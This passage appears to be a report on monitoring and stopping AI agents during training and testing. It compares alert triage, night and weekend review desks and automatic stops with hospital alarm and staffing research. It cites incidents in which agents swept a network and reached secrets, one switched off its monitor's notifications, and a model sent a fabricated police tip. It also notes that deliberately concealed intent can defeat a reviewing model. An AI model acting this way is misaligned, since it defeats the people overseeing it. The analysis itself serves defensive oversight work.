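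*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. It took another 128 alarms an hour, roughly the existing load at the busier hospitals, to slow high-severity confirmations by one second, but only about five to slow low-severity ones by the same amount. Confirming an alarm is closer to acknowledging it than to acting on it, so the study may miss some of the effect of alarm load. Still, it suggests that staff can keep responding quickly to the alarms they think matter as load rises, if the system labels those alarms reliably.

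There is decent evidence that heavy alarm loads are associated with slower responses. The evidence on the size of the effect is weak, and nobody has shown that halving the alarms would halve the delay.

### What happened when hospitals turned alarms down

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, all at single hospitals. Some reductions were very large. A children's ward went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40 after staff combined several changes, including fresh electrodes every day and earlier removal of monitors from patients who no longer needed them. A cardiac unit cut audible alarms by 89%. Most studies changed several things at once, so Paine and colleagues could not tell which change had worked. Only five of the eight checked whether patients were still safe.

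A randomised trial in a recovery room changed only the blood oxygen level below which monitors sounded an alarm, lowering it from the usual 90% to 85%. This cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients then had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual limit. Some of the alarms between 85% and 90% had presumably prompted a nurse to act before the patient got worse, though by most definitions they would have looked like nuisance alarms.

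Hospitals can also make a monitor wait a few seconds before it sounds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay would have silenced most of them, but it would also have delayed the warning of a sudden, severe fall in oxygen. AI companies should be careful about copying this. A baby's oxygen often recovers by itself, but an agent can send a file to an outside address in a second or two, and waiting won't bring the file back.

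### Thresholds, groups, tiers and samples

The simplest way to shorten a queue is to raise the threshold, so that the monitor flags only the sessions it scores as most suspicious. Before doing so, a company can run past confirmed problems through the stricter setting and count how many it would miss. A handful of confirmed problems will give only a rough estimate.

Grouping alerts removes duplicates without hiding anything new. Drew and colleagues recommended that monitors report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can persist for days, only when it starts or stops. The VA clinicians Hysong and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar, and one asked for a single alert when several abnormal results for a patient arrived together. An AI monitor could likewise send one alert with a count of 300 when an agent tries the same blocked address 300 times.

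A new alert can go unseen if it joins a group that a reviewer has already closed. The system should therefore reopen the group and show the earlier decision beside the new alert.

The lowest severity tier is often the largest, and reviewers can read a random sample of it, say 30 alerts out of 600. The sample is meant to check whether the tier's alerts are really minor, not to catch every problem. If two of the 30 are serious, the tier probably contains about 40 serious alerts, and staff need to read all of it and change its definition.

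Alert tiers need maintenance. Drew's hospital had changed the manufacturer's default alert for atrial fibrillation from a silent message to an audible beep, and had made several other silent alarms audible. Each change probably seemed prudent at the time, but persistent atrial fibrillation turned out to be one of the main causes of excessive alarms.

### A second AI model reads first

A company can also have another AI model examine each alert and pass on only those that seem to need a person. OpenAI has tried something similar with its coding agents, which work in a restricted workspace called a sandbox and need permission to act outside it. Until April 2026, the agents had to stop and ask the user each time, unless the user had switched the restrictions off.

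Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* how asking users for permission went wrong. Some users removed the restrictions, some approved commands they didn't understand because of inexperience or "reviewer fatigue", and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". A second agent now judges each request instead. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission, of which the second agent approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the refused cases the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and only three requests reached a person.

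The second agent will sometimes be wrong, but if it had always been right, 99% of the old interruptions would have been unnecessary, which is close to the invented monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the agent was tested on mostly artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of over-eager actions, such as unintended data transfers. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by hidden instructions in three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the misses minor. They also warn that this check does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its purpose, because such a model may make requests that look harmless.

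*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's computers for break-ins, can't keep up, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely, probably because people count different things. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research with rates approaching 99% and industry reports of 40% to 45%.

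AI triage can help these teams. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Analysts using it found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Bono works for Microsoft, and the 6.5 figure is the best result, but the trial is still valuable because it measured what people did with the software's help. Part of the gain came from putting the likeliest attacks at the top of the queue, which discards no reports as long as someone eventually reviews the whole queue.

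Tests of AI models deciding alone have produced mixed results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than any review desk sees. On a second set, it caught four of five attacks, but a sample of five is too small to show much.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them connected with the attack. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, and the agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each one. When an agent's searches returned no records, it usually treated this as a reason to close the alert, although it may have searched in the wrong place. Asking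 an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one arrangement, the second check corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another argues against it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

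That is a big improvement, but the sample made good results easier to get. Two detection rules, both about failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A company that forwarded everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without AI. The comparison between the agents is still informative because they all handled the same alerts, and the principle of requiring more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it is easy to adopt.

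If these rates held for the hypothetical monitor, the better system would reduce the monitor's 1,009 alerts to about 21, nearly nine of them real. An ordinary agent that missed 40% of real alerts would discard three or four of the nine every day.

Giving a model more context also seems to help. Elastic, a software company, reported in August 2026 that its internal triage agents' verdicts had gone from 60% to 92% correct without a change of model. It had given the agents investigation guides, data on users' risk and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar alerts in the past 30 days. The figure comes from a vendor describing its own product, and agents that learn from past closures can also learn analysts' mistakes. An agent that had read the June decision at OpenAI might have learned to dismiss strange network activity from a hacking test.

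Other teams use AI to shorten the time spent reading alerts without reducing their number. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked inside a security centre and found that analysts spent much of their time gathering the same evidence from several systems. They built an assistant to gather it and told analysts to treat its output as support for their own decision. Halving the reading time frees as many hours as removing half the alerts, and reviewers still receive every alert.

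### What a filter throws away

The main objection to filtering alerts is that each filter can discard an important one, and these losses add up. If a monitor catches 90% of serious sessions and a second model passes on 90% of those, only 81% reach a reviewer. The missed sessions may also be the most serious ones, since a model that hides its intentions well enough to fool one AI system has a fair chance of fooling a similar one.

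Sending fewer alerts may also make reviewers less watchful. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney argues that operators check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so they are more likely to miss its rare errors. Coney offers no measurements, but the idea is plausible, and it partly contradicts the case for precision, which assumes that people read more carefully when alerts are usually real. Both could be true if people read the alerts they receive more carefully but forget to ask about the ones they don't receive.

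People who favour filtering reply that a company can audit a random sample of what the filter discards. How quickly an audit finds mistakes depends on the sample size and on how many real alerts the filter misses. Suppose the filter discards about 990 alerts a day and an auditor reads 50 of them. If the filter misses 40% of the real alerts, the auditor will find a mistake roughly every five or six days, so the company will soon notice that the filter is bad. If it misses 3%, the auditor will find a mistake about once in ten weeks.

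It therefore takes a long time to show through clean audits that the filter rarely discards real alerts. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find no real alerts, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 300 clean audits, the rate could still be 1%, or ten real alerts a day, which is more real alerts than the monitor raises in total. Showing that the filter probably loses fewer than one a day takes about 3,000 clean audits, or two months of work.

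Coney would also sample the events that the system never flagged. That makes sense for card fraud, where misses are fairly common. But in the invented example, the monitor misses one serious session a day among 99,000, so an auditor reading 50 a day would take more than five years, on average, to find one. Planting test cases and sampling more heavily from agents with access to sensitive systems would reveal more.

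Auditors should preferably not be the people who work the live queue. Adding 50 discarded alerts a day to a queue of 21 would cut its precision from about 42% to 12%, undoing much of the filter's benefit. A separate auditor can also read the evidence before seeing the model's verdict. The company has to keep the discarded alerts and their evidence for this, as Anthropic had kept the conversations it later scanned.

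The other safeguard is never to filter the top tier. Any alert that an agent may have left its environment, attacked an outside system or interfered with its own monitoring would go straight to a person, however confident the second model was that it was harmless. Fixed rules should decide what belongs in this tier where possible, because a model that grades severity can lose a serious alert by grading it as minor. The company has to accept some false alarms at three in the morning. It also has to refuse most requests to add categories to the tier, because reviewers will start to skim these alerts too if there are 200 a day.

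## Staffing a review desk on nights and weekends

Supporters of a staffed review desk argue that alerts, even top-tier ones, wait overnight and on weekends because the people who could judge them are asleep or away. They say the only solution is a dedicated desk whose reviewers do nothing else during their shifts.

On this view, the other remedies assume that someone is available to read alerts. A deadline can pass an alert from a sleeping owner to a sleeping backup, and a filter can shorten a queue that nobody will open until Monday. OpenAI's record gives this argument mixed support, since staff read the three alerts that came in on weekends in the summer of 2026.

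### A weekend's backlog

Suppose a monitor raises one alert an hour, day and night, and each takes 20 minutes to read. Two reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, and they leave on Friday with an empty queue.

The reviewers are away for 64 hours over the weekend, and one alert arrives each hour, so on Monday morning 64 alerts are waiting, the oldest of them 64 hours old. Together the reviewers read six alerts an hour, so the queue then shrinks by five an hour.

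Monday, nine to five: 64 − (8 × 5) = 24

Monday night: 24 + 16 = 40

Tuesday, nine to five: 40 − (8 × 5) = 0

The queue clears at five on Tuesday. If the reviewers take the oldest alerts first, an alert that arrives at nine on Monday, when both are at work, waits until 11:40 on Tuesday. The average wait over the week is about 21 hours. Sorting by severity would put a serious alert at the top of the list, but nobody would see the list before Monday.

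The week's 168 alerts take 56 hours to read, and the two reviewers have 80 hours between them. Doubling the team would clear the backlog shortly before 3 p.m. on Monday, but the oldest alert would still be 64 hours old when someone opened it.

Staggering the two reviewers' days helps far more. If one works Monday to Friday and the other Wednesday to Sunday, someone comes in every morning, no alert waits longer than 16 hours, and the average wait falls to about seven hours. On the four days when one of them works alone, reading the day's 24 alerts takes the entire eight-hour shift, so a busy Saturday would spill into Sunday.

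The 16-hour night remains. Closing it takes one seat with someone in it round the clock:

168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 4.2 people

Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people if leave, sickness and training take up 15% of everyone's time. If one alert arrives at random each hour on average and takes 20 minutes to review, it would wait about five minutes on average while the reviewer finishes an earlier one. The reviewer would be reading for only a third of the shift, so the company would be paying for 112 hours a week in which no alert is open. The same seat could take two alerts an hour with an average wait of about 20 minutes, so a desk makes more sense for a company with many alerts, or for several teams that share one.

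### Nights and weekends in hospitals

Hospitals usually have fewer staff on nights and weekends, and researchers have long asked whether this harms patients. Bell and Redelmeier (2001), in *Mortality among patients admitted to hospitals on weekends as compared with weekdays*, analysed 3,789,917 emergency admissions in Ontario between 1988 and 1997. They picked three diseases in advance, presumably ones for which a weekend delay would matter, and three others as controls.

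Among patients with a ruptured aortic aneurysm, a burst in the body's main artery, 42% of those admitted at a weekend died, compared with 36% of those admitted on a weekday. For a blood clot in the lung, the figures were 13% and 11%. For acute epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway, they were 1.7% and 0.3%, but there were only 1,139 admissions, so that difference depends on a few deaths. Death rates did not differ significantly for the control conditions, which were heart attack, bleeding in the brain and hip fracture.

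Bell and Redelmeier also looked at the 100 conditions that caused the most deaths and found that weekend mortality was significantly higher for 23 of them and significantly lower for none. Chance alone would produce two or three in each direction, so it doesn't explain the difference. The cause is harder to identify, because heart attack, one of the control conditions, is also an emergency, and thin staffing should have harmed those patients too.

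Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *The Weekend Effect in Hospitalized Patients*, a meta-analysis of about 52 million patients, found a 19% higher risk of death for weekend admissions than for weekday admissions (4.26% compared with 3.62%).

Deaths after admission depend partly on who comes to hospital. Cardiac arrest among inpatients is a closer comparison for an alert awaiting review, because survival depends on how quickly somebody notices and responds. *Disparities in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Time of Day* (2026) reviews the research, including an analysis of 86,748 arrests by Peberdy and colleagues (2008). In that analysis, 19.8% of patients whose hearts stopped during the day or evening lived to leave hospital, compared with 14.7% at night.

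For cardiac arrests during the day and evening, survival was 20.6% on weekdays and 17.4% at weekends. For arrests at night, it was nearly the same, at 14.6% on weekdays and 14.8% at weekends. This may be because ward staffing doesn't differ much between weeknights and weekend nights.

Night staff also more often found no electrical activity in the heart, in 39.6% of arrests compared with 33.5% by day. A heart in this state has often passed through a rhythm that a shock could have corrected. The difference could therefore mean that staff reached patients later at night, but it could also mean that the patients were sicker.

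Survival does not drop at night in every part of a hospital. In emergency departments it was steady through day and night, which Peberdy attributed to staffing, telling Scienceline that the emergency department is typically the only part of a hospital where supervising physicians regularly work at night. *Disparities in Survival* describes a British study that also found no difference by time of day among intensive care patients, who, like emergency patients, always have someone close by and watching.

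This is the best hospital evidence for a staffed desk, but it is observational. Peberdy's group speculated that emergency staff may have more advanced resuscitation training, and intensive care patients are monitored continuously, which would speed up the response at any hour.

In a study of 151,071 patients at 470 American hospitals, survival after cardiac arrest improved over 15 years but remained lower for arrests outside normal hours.

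### Sicker patients or thinner staffing

Another possible explanation for the weekend admission figures is that weekend patients are more seriously ill when they arrive. Walker, Mason and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays*, using 503,938 emergency admissions to four Oxford hospitals between 2006 and 2014. Within 30 days, 4.7% of weekday patients and 5.1% of weekend patients had died.

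Earlier studies had adjusted for age, diagnosis and other long-term illnesses but had no direct measure of how ill each person was on arrival. Walker and colleagues added 15 routine blood tests, which accounted for 33% of the excess mortality for Saturday, 52% for Sunday and 87% for public holidays, compared with Wednesday. Some reduction would be expected if weekend patients arrive sicker. Fewer people came in at weekends, and a smaller share of them had normal results, which suggests that people with milder problems wait for Monday.

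The timing of the remaining excess is also evidence against staffing as the cause. The excess was mainly among patients who arrived between 11:00 and 15:00, and the researchers found none on weekend nights, although senior doctors and scans are hard to get throughout the weekend.

Unusually busy days had no more deaths than others either. Hospitals fix their rotas in advance, so a Saturday with more patients than a usual Saturday is in effect understaffed. Walker and colleagues had no staffing records, though, and they accept that their measures of workload may have been inadequate. Only 54% of the admissions had all 15 test results.

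The High-intensity Specialist-Led Acute Care (HiSLAC) project, led by the University of Birmingham, measured staffing directly. In its first phase, Aldridge, Bion and colleagues (2016), in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England*, found that emergency patients on a Sunday received less than half the specialist time of those on a Wednesday, and that deaths among Sunday admissions were 13% higher. But the hospitals where specialist cover fell most at the weekend did not have the largest excess of weekend deaths. Aldridge and colleagues warned that this preliminary comparison could not rule out staffing as a cause.

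Greater Birmingham Chambers (2021) reported that HiSLAC's final results showed no link between the weekend effect and specialist availability, and that weekend patients were sicker and frailer. The project also had 81 doctors review 4,000 patient records from 20 hospital trusts to judge the quality of care (Medical Xpress, 2021). The project's funder titled its summary *Hospital emergency care is as good at the weekend as on weekdays*. Some of the same researchers had already studied a single trust using a score based on vital signs, and published the results as *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions* (Sun, Girling and colleagues, 2018).

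*The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the health system itself probably contributes to higher weekend mortality. It covers 13 years on an internal medicine ward in Slovakia, where 15.6% of weekend patients died compared with 10.5% of weekday patients. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 31% higher at weekends. The Oxford result is a reason for caution here, since adjustments that leave out how ill patients are on arrival can still leave a large excess of weekend deaths.

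The evidence that thin weekend staffing kills newly admitted patients is weak overall. It has limited relevance to a review desk, because the English hospitals all had doctors on duty at weekends and differed only in how many. A company that reviews alerts only in office hours has nobody reading them for 64 hours each weekend. The studies also measured deaths, not how long warnings went unread.

The Oxford study gives a company reason to be careful when it compares its own weekday and weekend alerts. Staff probably start fewer jobs on a Saturday, so long unattended runs from Friday will make up more of the traffic. Weekend alerts may therefore be more serious regardless of who reviews them, and the company should compare alerts of the same kind before it blames the rota.

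### Two central monitoring desks

Some hospital groups already run something close to a review desk. The largest study, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), covers 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California.

Software scored each ward patient every hour from test results, vital signs and medical history. It raised an alert when it estimated at least an 8% risk that the patient would die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. The alerts went to a specially trained nurse working remotely, and ward staff did not see them. The remote nurse read the patient's record and, if necessary, called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient in person and contacted the doctor. The remote nurse then followed the case to check that the agreed steps had happened.

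The rapid-response nurses were on duty at all hours and had no regular patients of their own, so they did not have to interrupt a ward round to answer a call from the desk.

Kaiser Permanente introduced the programme one hospital or small group of hospitals at a time between August 2016 and early 2019. This let researchers compare 15,487 hospital stays with an alert at hospitals running the programme with 28,462 stays at hospitals that had not started it yet. For the second group, software worked out afterwards when an alert would have occurred.

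| Outcome for patients who reached the alert threshold | Programme running | Programme not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Entered intensive care during the stay | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (plausible range 10% to 22%), or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so the extra attention to the others does not seem to have harmed them.

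The desk could work because it served 19 hospitals. Over the whole study, about 34 patients a day reached the threshold, or fewer than two per hospital, which is too few for any single hospital to keep a nurse at a screen all night. Escobar and colleagues note that the arrangement may not be feasible for many hospitals. An AI company with several research groups has the same reason to have them share one desk.

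Only the study's first three hospitals went in random order, so other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the benefit. The researchers found no change in treatment or in how often staff measured vital signs that was large enough to explain the lower death rate, but they could not rule out a general change in the hospitals' culture.

The third limit matters most for staffing. The study compared a complete programme with no alerts at all, so it can't show how much the desk added. At two pilot hospitals, clinicians had seen the scores directly on a dashboard, but the main analysis excluded those hospitals. A cluster-randomised trial in 74 hospital units, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, also found fewer deaths with an automated warning system (0.55% compared with 0.95%). This further supports the warnings themselves but doesn't show who should read them.

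Some indirect evidence supports the desk. Escobar and colleagues describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues of another automated score, which changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. The contrast is what one would expect if having someone screen the alerts first helps, although the different hospital and score could also explain it.

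Technicians at the second desk watched the heart rhythms of patients outside intensive care at Cleveland Clinic and three regional hospitals, working from another building. Daniel Cantillon, who led the study and directed the unit, and his colleagues argued that ordinary activity at a nursing station "might potentially distract on-site personnel from continuous vigilant patient monitoring", as Healio (2016) reported. Elsewhere, staff often watch monitors as an extra duty. PSNet notes that some smaller hospitals expect intensive care nurses to watch other units' monitors while looking after their own patients.

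Over 13 months from March 2014, the Cleveland desk handled 99,048 patients on 61 nursing units and sent 410,534 notifications, according to Cardiovascular Business. It detected 79% of the changes in heart rate or rhythm that occurred within an hour of a call to the emergency team. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that when technicians judged that a patient was about to arrest and called the team directly, 93% of those patients regained a heartbeat.

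Neither percentage shows what ward staff would have achieved without the desk. The technicians also chose the cases behind the 93%, probably those where the danger was clearest and there was still time to act.

Notifications averaged about 17 a day for each nursing unit, and about 42% concerned problems such as loose leads and lost signals. A desk that passes on this many does not protect the people receiving them from alert fatigue. The Kaiser Permanente nurses' job also included screening alerts, and an AI company would need to decide whether it was hiring people to screen alerts or to relay them.

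### Four ways to cover the clock

A company can review alerts only during office hours, put people on call from home, spread reviewers across time zones (often called "follow the sun"), or staff a desk on nights and weekends. The table uses the hypothetical monitor that raises one alert an hour.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Cost | Fatigue | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 64 hours | Two reviewers | Low, apart from a rushed Monday | Research team is nearby |
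| On call from home | Perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for alerts that page; 64 hours for the rest | Two reviewers, plus pay and time off for those on call | Broken sleep, worse with each page | High if the people who built the system take turns |
| Follow the sun, weekdays only | Minutes on weekdays; 48 hours at weekends | Three reviewers, one at each site | Low | Every site needs people who know the work |
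| Staffed desk | Minutes | 4.2 reviewers before leave, about five after | Night shifts | General; specialists are a phone call away |

Reviewers can be on call from home when alerts are rare. This monitor would page them too often, 64 times between Friday evening and Monday morning. If only one alert in 50 were serious enough to page, the reviewer would get about three pages a week, two or three of them outside office hours. This relies on accurate severity grades, because a serious weekend alert graded as moderate would wait until Monday. OpenAI limits its round-the-clock pages in a similar way.

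Follow-the-sun staffing covers nights better than weekends. In winter, reviewers working nine to five in San Francisco, London and Singapore cover exactly 24 hours. In summer, San Francisco and London set their clocks forward an hour but Singapore doesn't, which leaves a one-hour gap after the San Francisco reviewers go home.

The larger problem is that staff in all three cities have the same two days off. When the San Francisco office closes on Friday, it is already Saturday in Singapore, where nobody starts work until Monday morning, 48 hours later. With one reviewer at each site, the average wait is about ten hours, compared with seven when two people in one office split the weekend between them. A site in a country where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday would shorten the gap. Each site also hands its open alerts to the next, so there are three handoffs every working day.

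A staffed desk has the shortest delays, but its night reviewers will probably perform worse than its day reviewers. Hospitals staff their wards all night, yet more patients die after a cardiac arrest at night than during the day. Scienceline reported that the researchers pointed to the "decreased physical and psychological performance" of health workers as one possible reason, along with less experienced staff. A company that gives night shifts to its newest recruits would have someone at the desk but lose much of the benefit. Quiet nights are also a problem, because a reviewer who reads one alert an hour and has nothing else to do may be slow to notice that the next one is different.

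A plausible compromise for a medium-sized company is to have a reviewer on site every day, including weekends, and to page someone at night for the most serious alerts. The 16-hour overnight wait would then apply only to alerts that the monitor had graded as less urgent.

### What the research team knows

The usual objection to a central desk is that its reviewers don't know the work. An agent that scans a network may be attacking it or running an assigned security test, and the people who designed the test can quickly tell which. A reviewer at a desk that serves 20 teams doesn't have that knowledge, so she may dismiss real problems or call for help on every alert.

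The dismissed alert of 27 June partly supports the objection. Having more people on duty that Saturday could have changed the advice only if one of them had known what the agents were supposed to be doing.

Stanford Hospital avoids the problem of staffing a review desk by sending its warnings directly to the patient's own nurse and physician, who then meet and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports that the hospital set the alert threshold so that about one warning in five was right. The nurse and physician, who know the patient best, therefore also see every false alarm, at any hour.

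Supporters of a desk reply that it only has to screen the alerts and call people who can settle the hard cases. At Kaiser Permanente, remote nurses decided whether a patient's record justified a call, and the doctor who knew the patient decided on treatment.

An AI company could work the same way. For example, an alert might arrive at 02:10 on a Sunday about an agent that tried to reach an outside address. The desk reviewer checks the written limits for that job, the red team's calendar and earlier alerts from the same job. If one of these fully explains what the agent did, she records which one did and closes the alert. If not, she wakes the researcher on call for that project and explains in two minutes what happened and what she has ruled out.

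If one alert in 20 needs such a call, researchers get about eight calls a week, six of them outside office hours. Without the desk, they would get 128 alerts a week outside office hours.

Doctors seem to respond to urgent calls when the calls are few and strictly chosen. In *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, a 2026 trial of urgent notifications from heart monitors that patients wear at home, 85% of the notifications led to unscheduled contact with a healthcare provider. The researchers deliberately set a high threshold. A pause in the heartbeat, for instance, had to last ten seconds before the physician was notified, which they admit is longer than most doctors would be comfortable with. The 85% figure therefore doesn't cover patients with shorter pauses, who got no urgent call.

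A reviewer who screens alerts can wrongly dismiss one before anyone with specialist knowledge has seen it. The rule from AI triage that dismissing an alert takes more evidence than passing it on would reduce this risk. The rule won't last if researchers complain each time she wakes them unnecessarily, so managers need to accept some unnecessary calls as normal.

It also helps if reviewers report to someone outside the research team, because they then have less reason to look for an innocent explanation. Researchers could spend an occasional week at the desk to share some of their knowledge and see how their alerts look to someone unfamiliar with the research.

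A desk that calls specialists reduces the on-call rota's work but doesn't replace the rota, because a specialist still has to answer. The researcher and the backup may both sleep through the phone. The desk reviewer then has to decide herself whether to pause the job, knowing less about it than either of them.

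## Stopping the AI system when nobody answers

A desk reviewer who can reach neither the researcher nor the backup has to decide alone whether to pause the job. Supporters of a default stop would settle this in advance by having unanswered alerts stop the job, because they think no rota is reliable enough to be the last safeguard.

An alert can go unanswered for many reasons, from a dead phone battery to a routing rule that names someone who has left the company. Each problem needs a different fix, but the company can respond to all of them at first by stopping the job. Stopping the job also reveals the missed alert, because the researcher running it will ask the next morning why it stopped.

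Another reason is that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Participants gave this warning at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Even people who are awake can be slow to act. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying in a discussion of attackers' AI tools that "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour".

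In the earlier invented example, an owner, a backup and a manager who take the same holidays all miss about 5.8% of alerts. Adding an automatic stop that fails one time in a hundred would leave about 0.06% of alerts with neither a response nor a stop, provided that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the people. If the stop relies on the messaging service that carries the pages, one outage could disable both the stop and the pages.

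### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

According to its August technical report, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. OpenAI already expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes of a page that the flag is false. In August, it was still building software that would end the evaluation if nobody responded to the page within "a short period of time".

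If everyone used the full time allowed, about an hour would pass between the flag and the pause. By October, notification typically took 15 minutes, which would reduce the total to about 45 minutes.

The expected pause is for people who answer the page but can't be sure, and it depends on their following the rule. If nobody answers, only the automatic ending stops the agents.

The on-call staff answered the alert of 27 June, so only the expected pause could have helped. The requirement to show that the flag was false might have changed the outcome, since the agents really were sweeping the network. But a responder could call a flag false because the conduct seems normal for a hacking test. OpenAI needs to say whether "false" means the event didn't happen or it was allowed.

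The alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July is a better test of an automatic stop. A rule that allowed 30 minutes for notification and 30 for a decision would have halted the agents by 13:03. According to the report's timeline, they reached the 956 secrets at 14:43, an hour and forty minutes later.

That calculation holds only if the software could have identified what to stop. The alert was about unusual activity by accounts connected to a shared service, and responders linked it to the ExploitGym test only later. An automatic rule would have had to halt every job using the service or wait for someone to make the link. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. These would help once staff know which type, agent or task is responsible.

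If OpenAI is right that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, there would have been plenty of time to wait an hour for an answer before stopping the system. But OpenAI ran this test itself after the incident, when it already knew what its monitors should look for. The next incident may produce different signs or move faster.

By the end of October, OpenAI's plan for the automatic stop had changed from ending the evaluation to pausing the activity unless someone dismissed the alert within 30 minutes. The later version is stricter about what counts as an answer, since someone could acknowledge the page and go back to sleep without dismissing the alert. It also disrupts the work less, because a paused job can usually resume.

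The Control Room service that OpenAI described in November can stop an AI system within 35 seconds. The company still has to connect it to the timer that tracks how long an alert has gone unanswered.

### Guidance from three US agencies

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

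*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends a written policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. A company could make an unanswered critical alert one of those scenarios. The agencies also want developers to be able to block, contain or terminate agents quickly after a near-miss, without waiting for a control incident. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, and a near-miss as an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

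The agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover control failures and monitor outages or tampering, The Vanguard USA reports. Such policies address a weakness in rules whose deadlines start when an alert arrives. Anthropic's disconnected classifier raised no alerts for eleven months, so no deadline would have passed. Under an outage policy, the company would have treated the lack of recorded flags as a reason to halt the work or restore the monitor.

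One way to stop an agent when nobody answers is to let it continue only while it receives a regular signal that its monitor is working. The signal should also confirm that alerts are reaching people, since OpenAI's monitor kept running in October after an agent had switched off the monitor's notifications. Letting the agent continue for perhaps a few minutes without the signal would keep a brief network fault from halting every job in the company. Even a monitor that is running may fail to recognise trouble. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a made-up tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

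According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend that once an incident has begun, developers automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, and preserve model weights, logs and environments as far as the investigation requires. A stop that deletes a temporary workspace could destroy the evidence a reviewer needs to decide whether the alert was real.

Before restarting, developers should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. OpenAI could have tried this before it resumed testing on 7 July. Developers should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and begin or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with that risk.

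Requiring leadership approval to restart a job after every false alarm would be a mistake. A researcher whose job stops at three in the morning because a monitor misread a log would need an executive's approval to restart it, and researchers would soon ask for the monitor to be removed. The full checks make sense after a real incident or near-miss, but after a false alarm the owner should only have to record the explanation and restart the job.

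The practices are not legal requirements, though the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company has acted reasonably. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A default stop requires that ability, but a company could have it and still leave an agent running all weekend because nobody gave the order to stop it.

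### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose the company loses *C* from a needless stop and *H* from a real incident that nobody attends to. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real. If the software stops the job, the company loses *C* only if the alert was false. If the job continues, the company loses *H* only if the alert was real.

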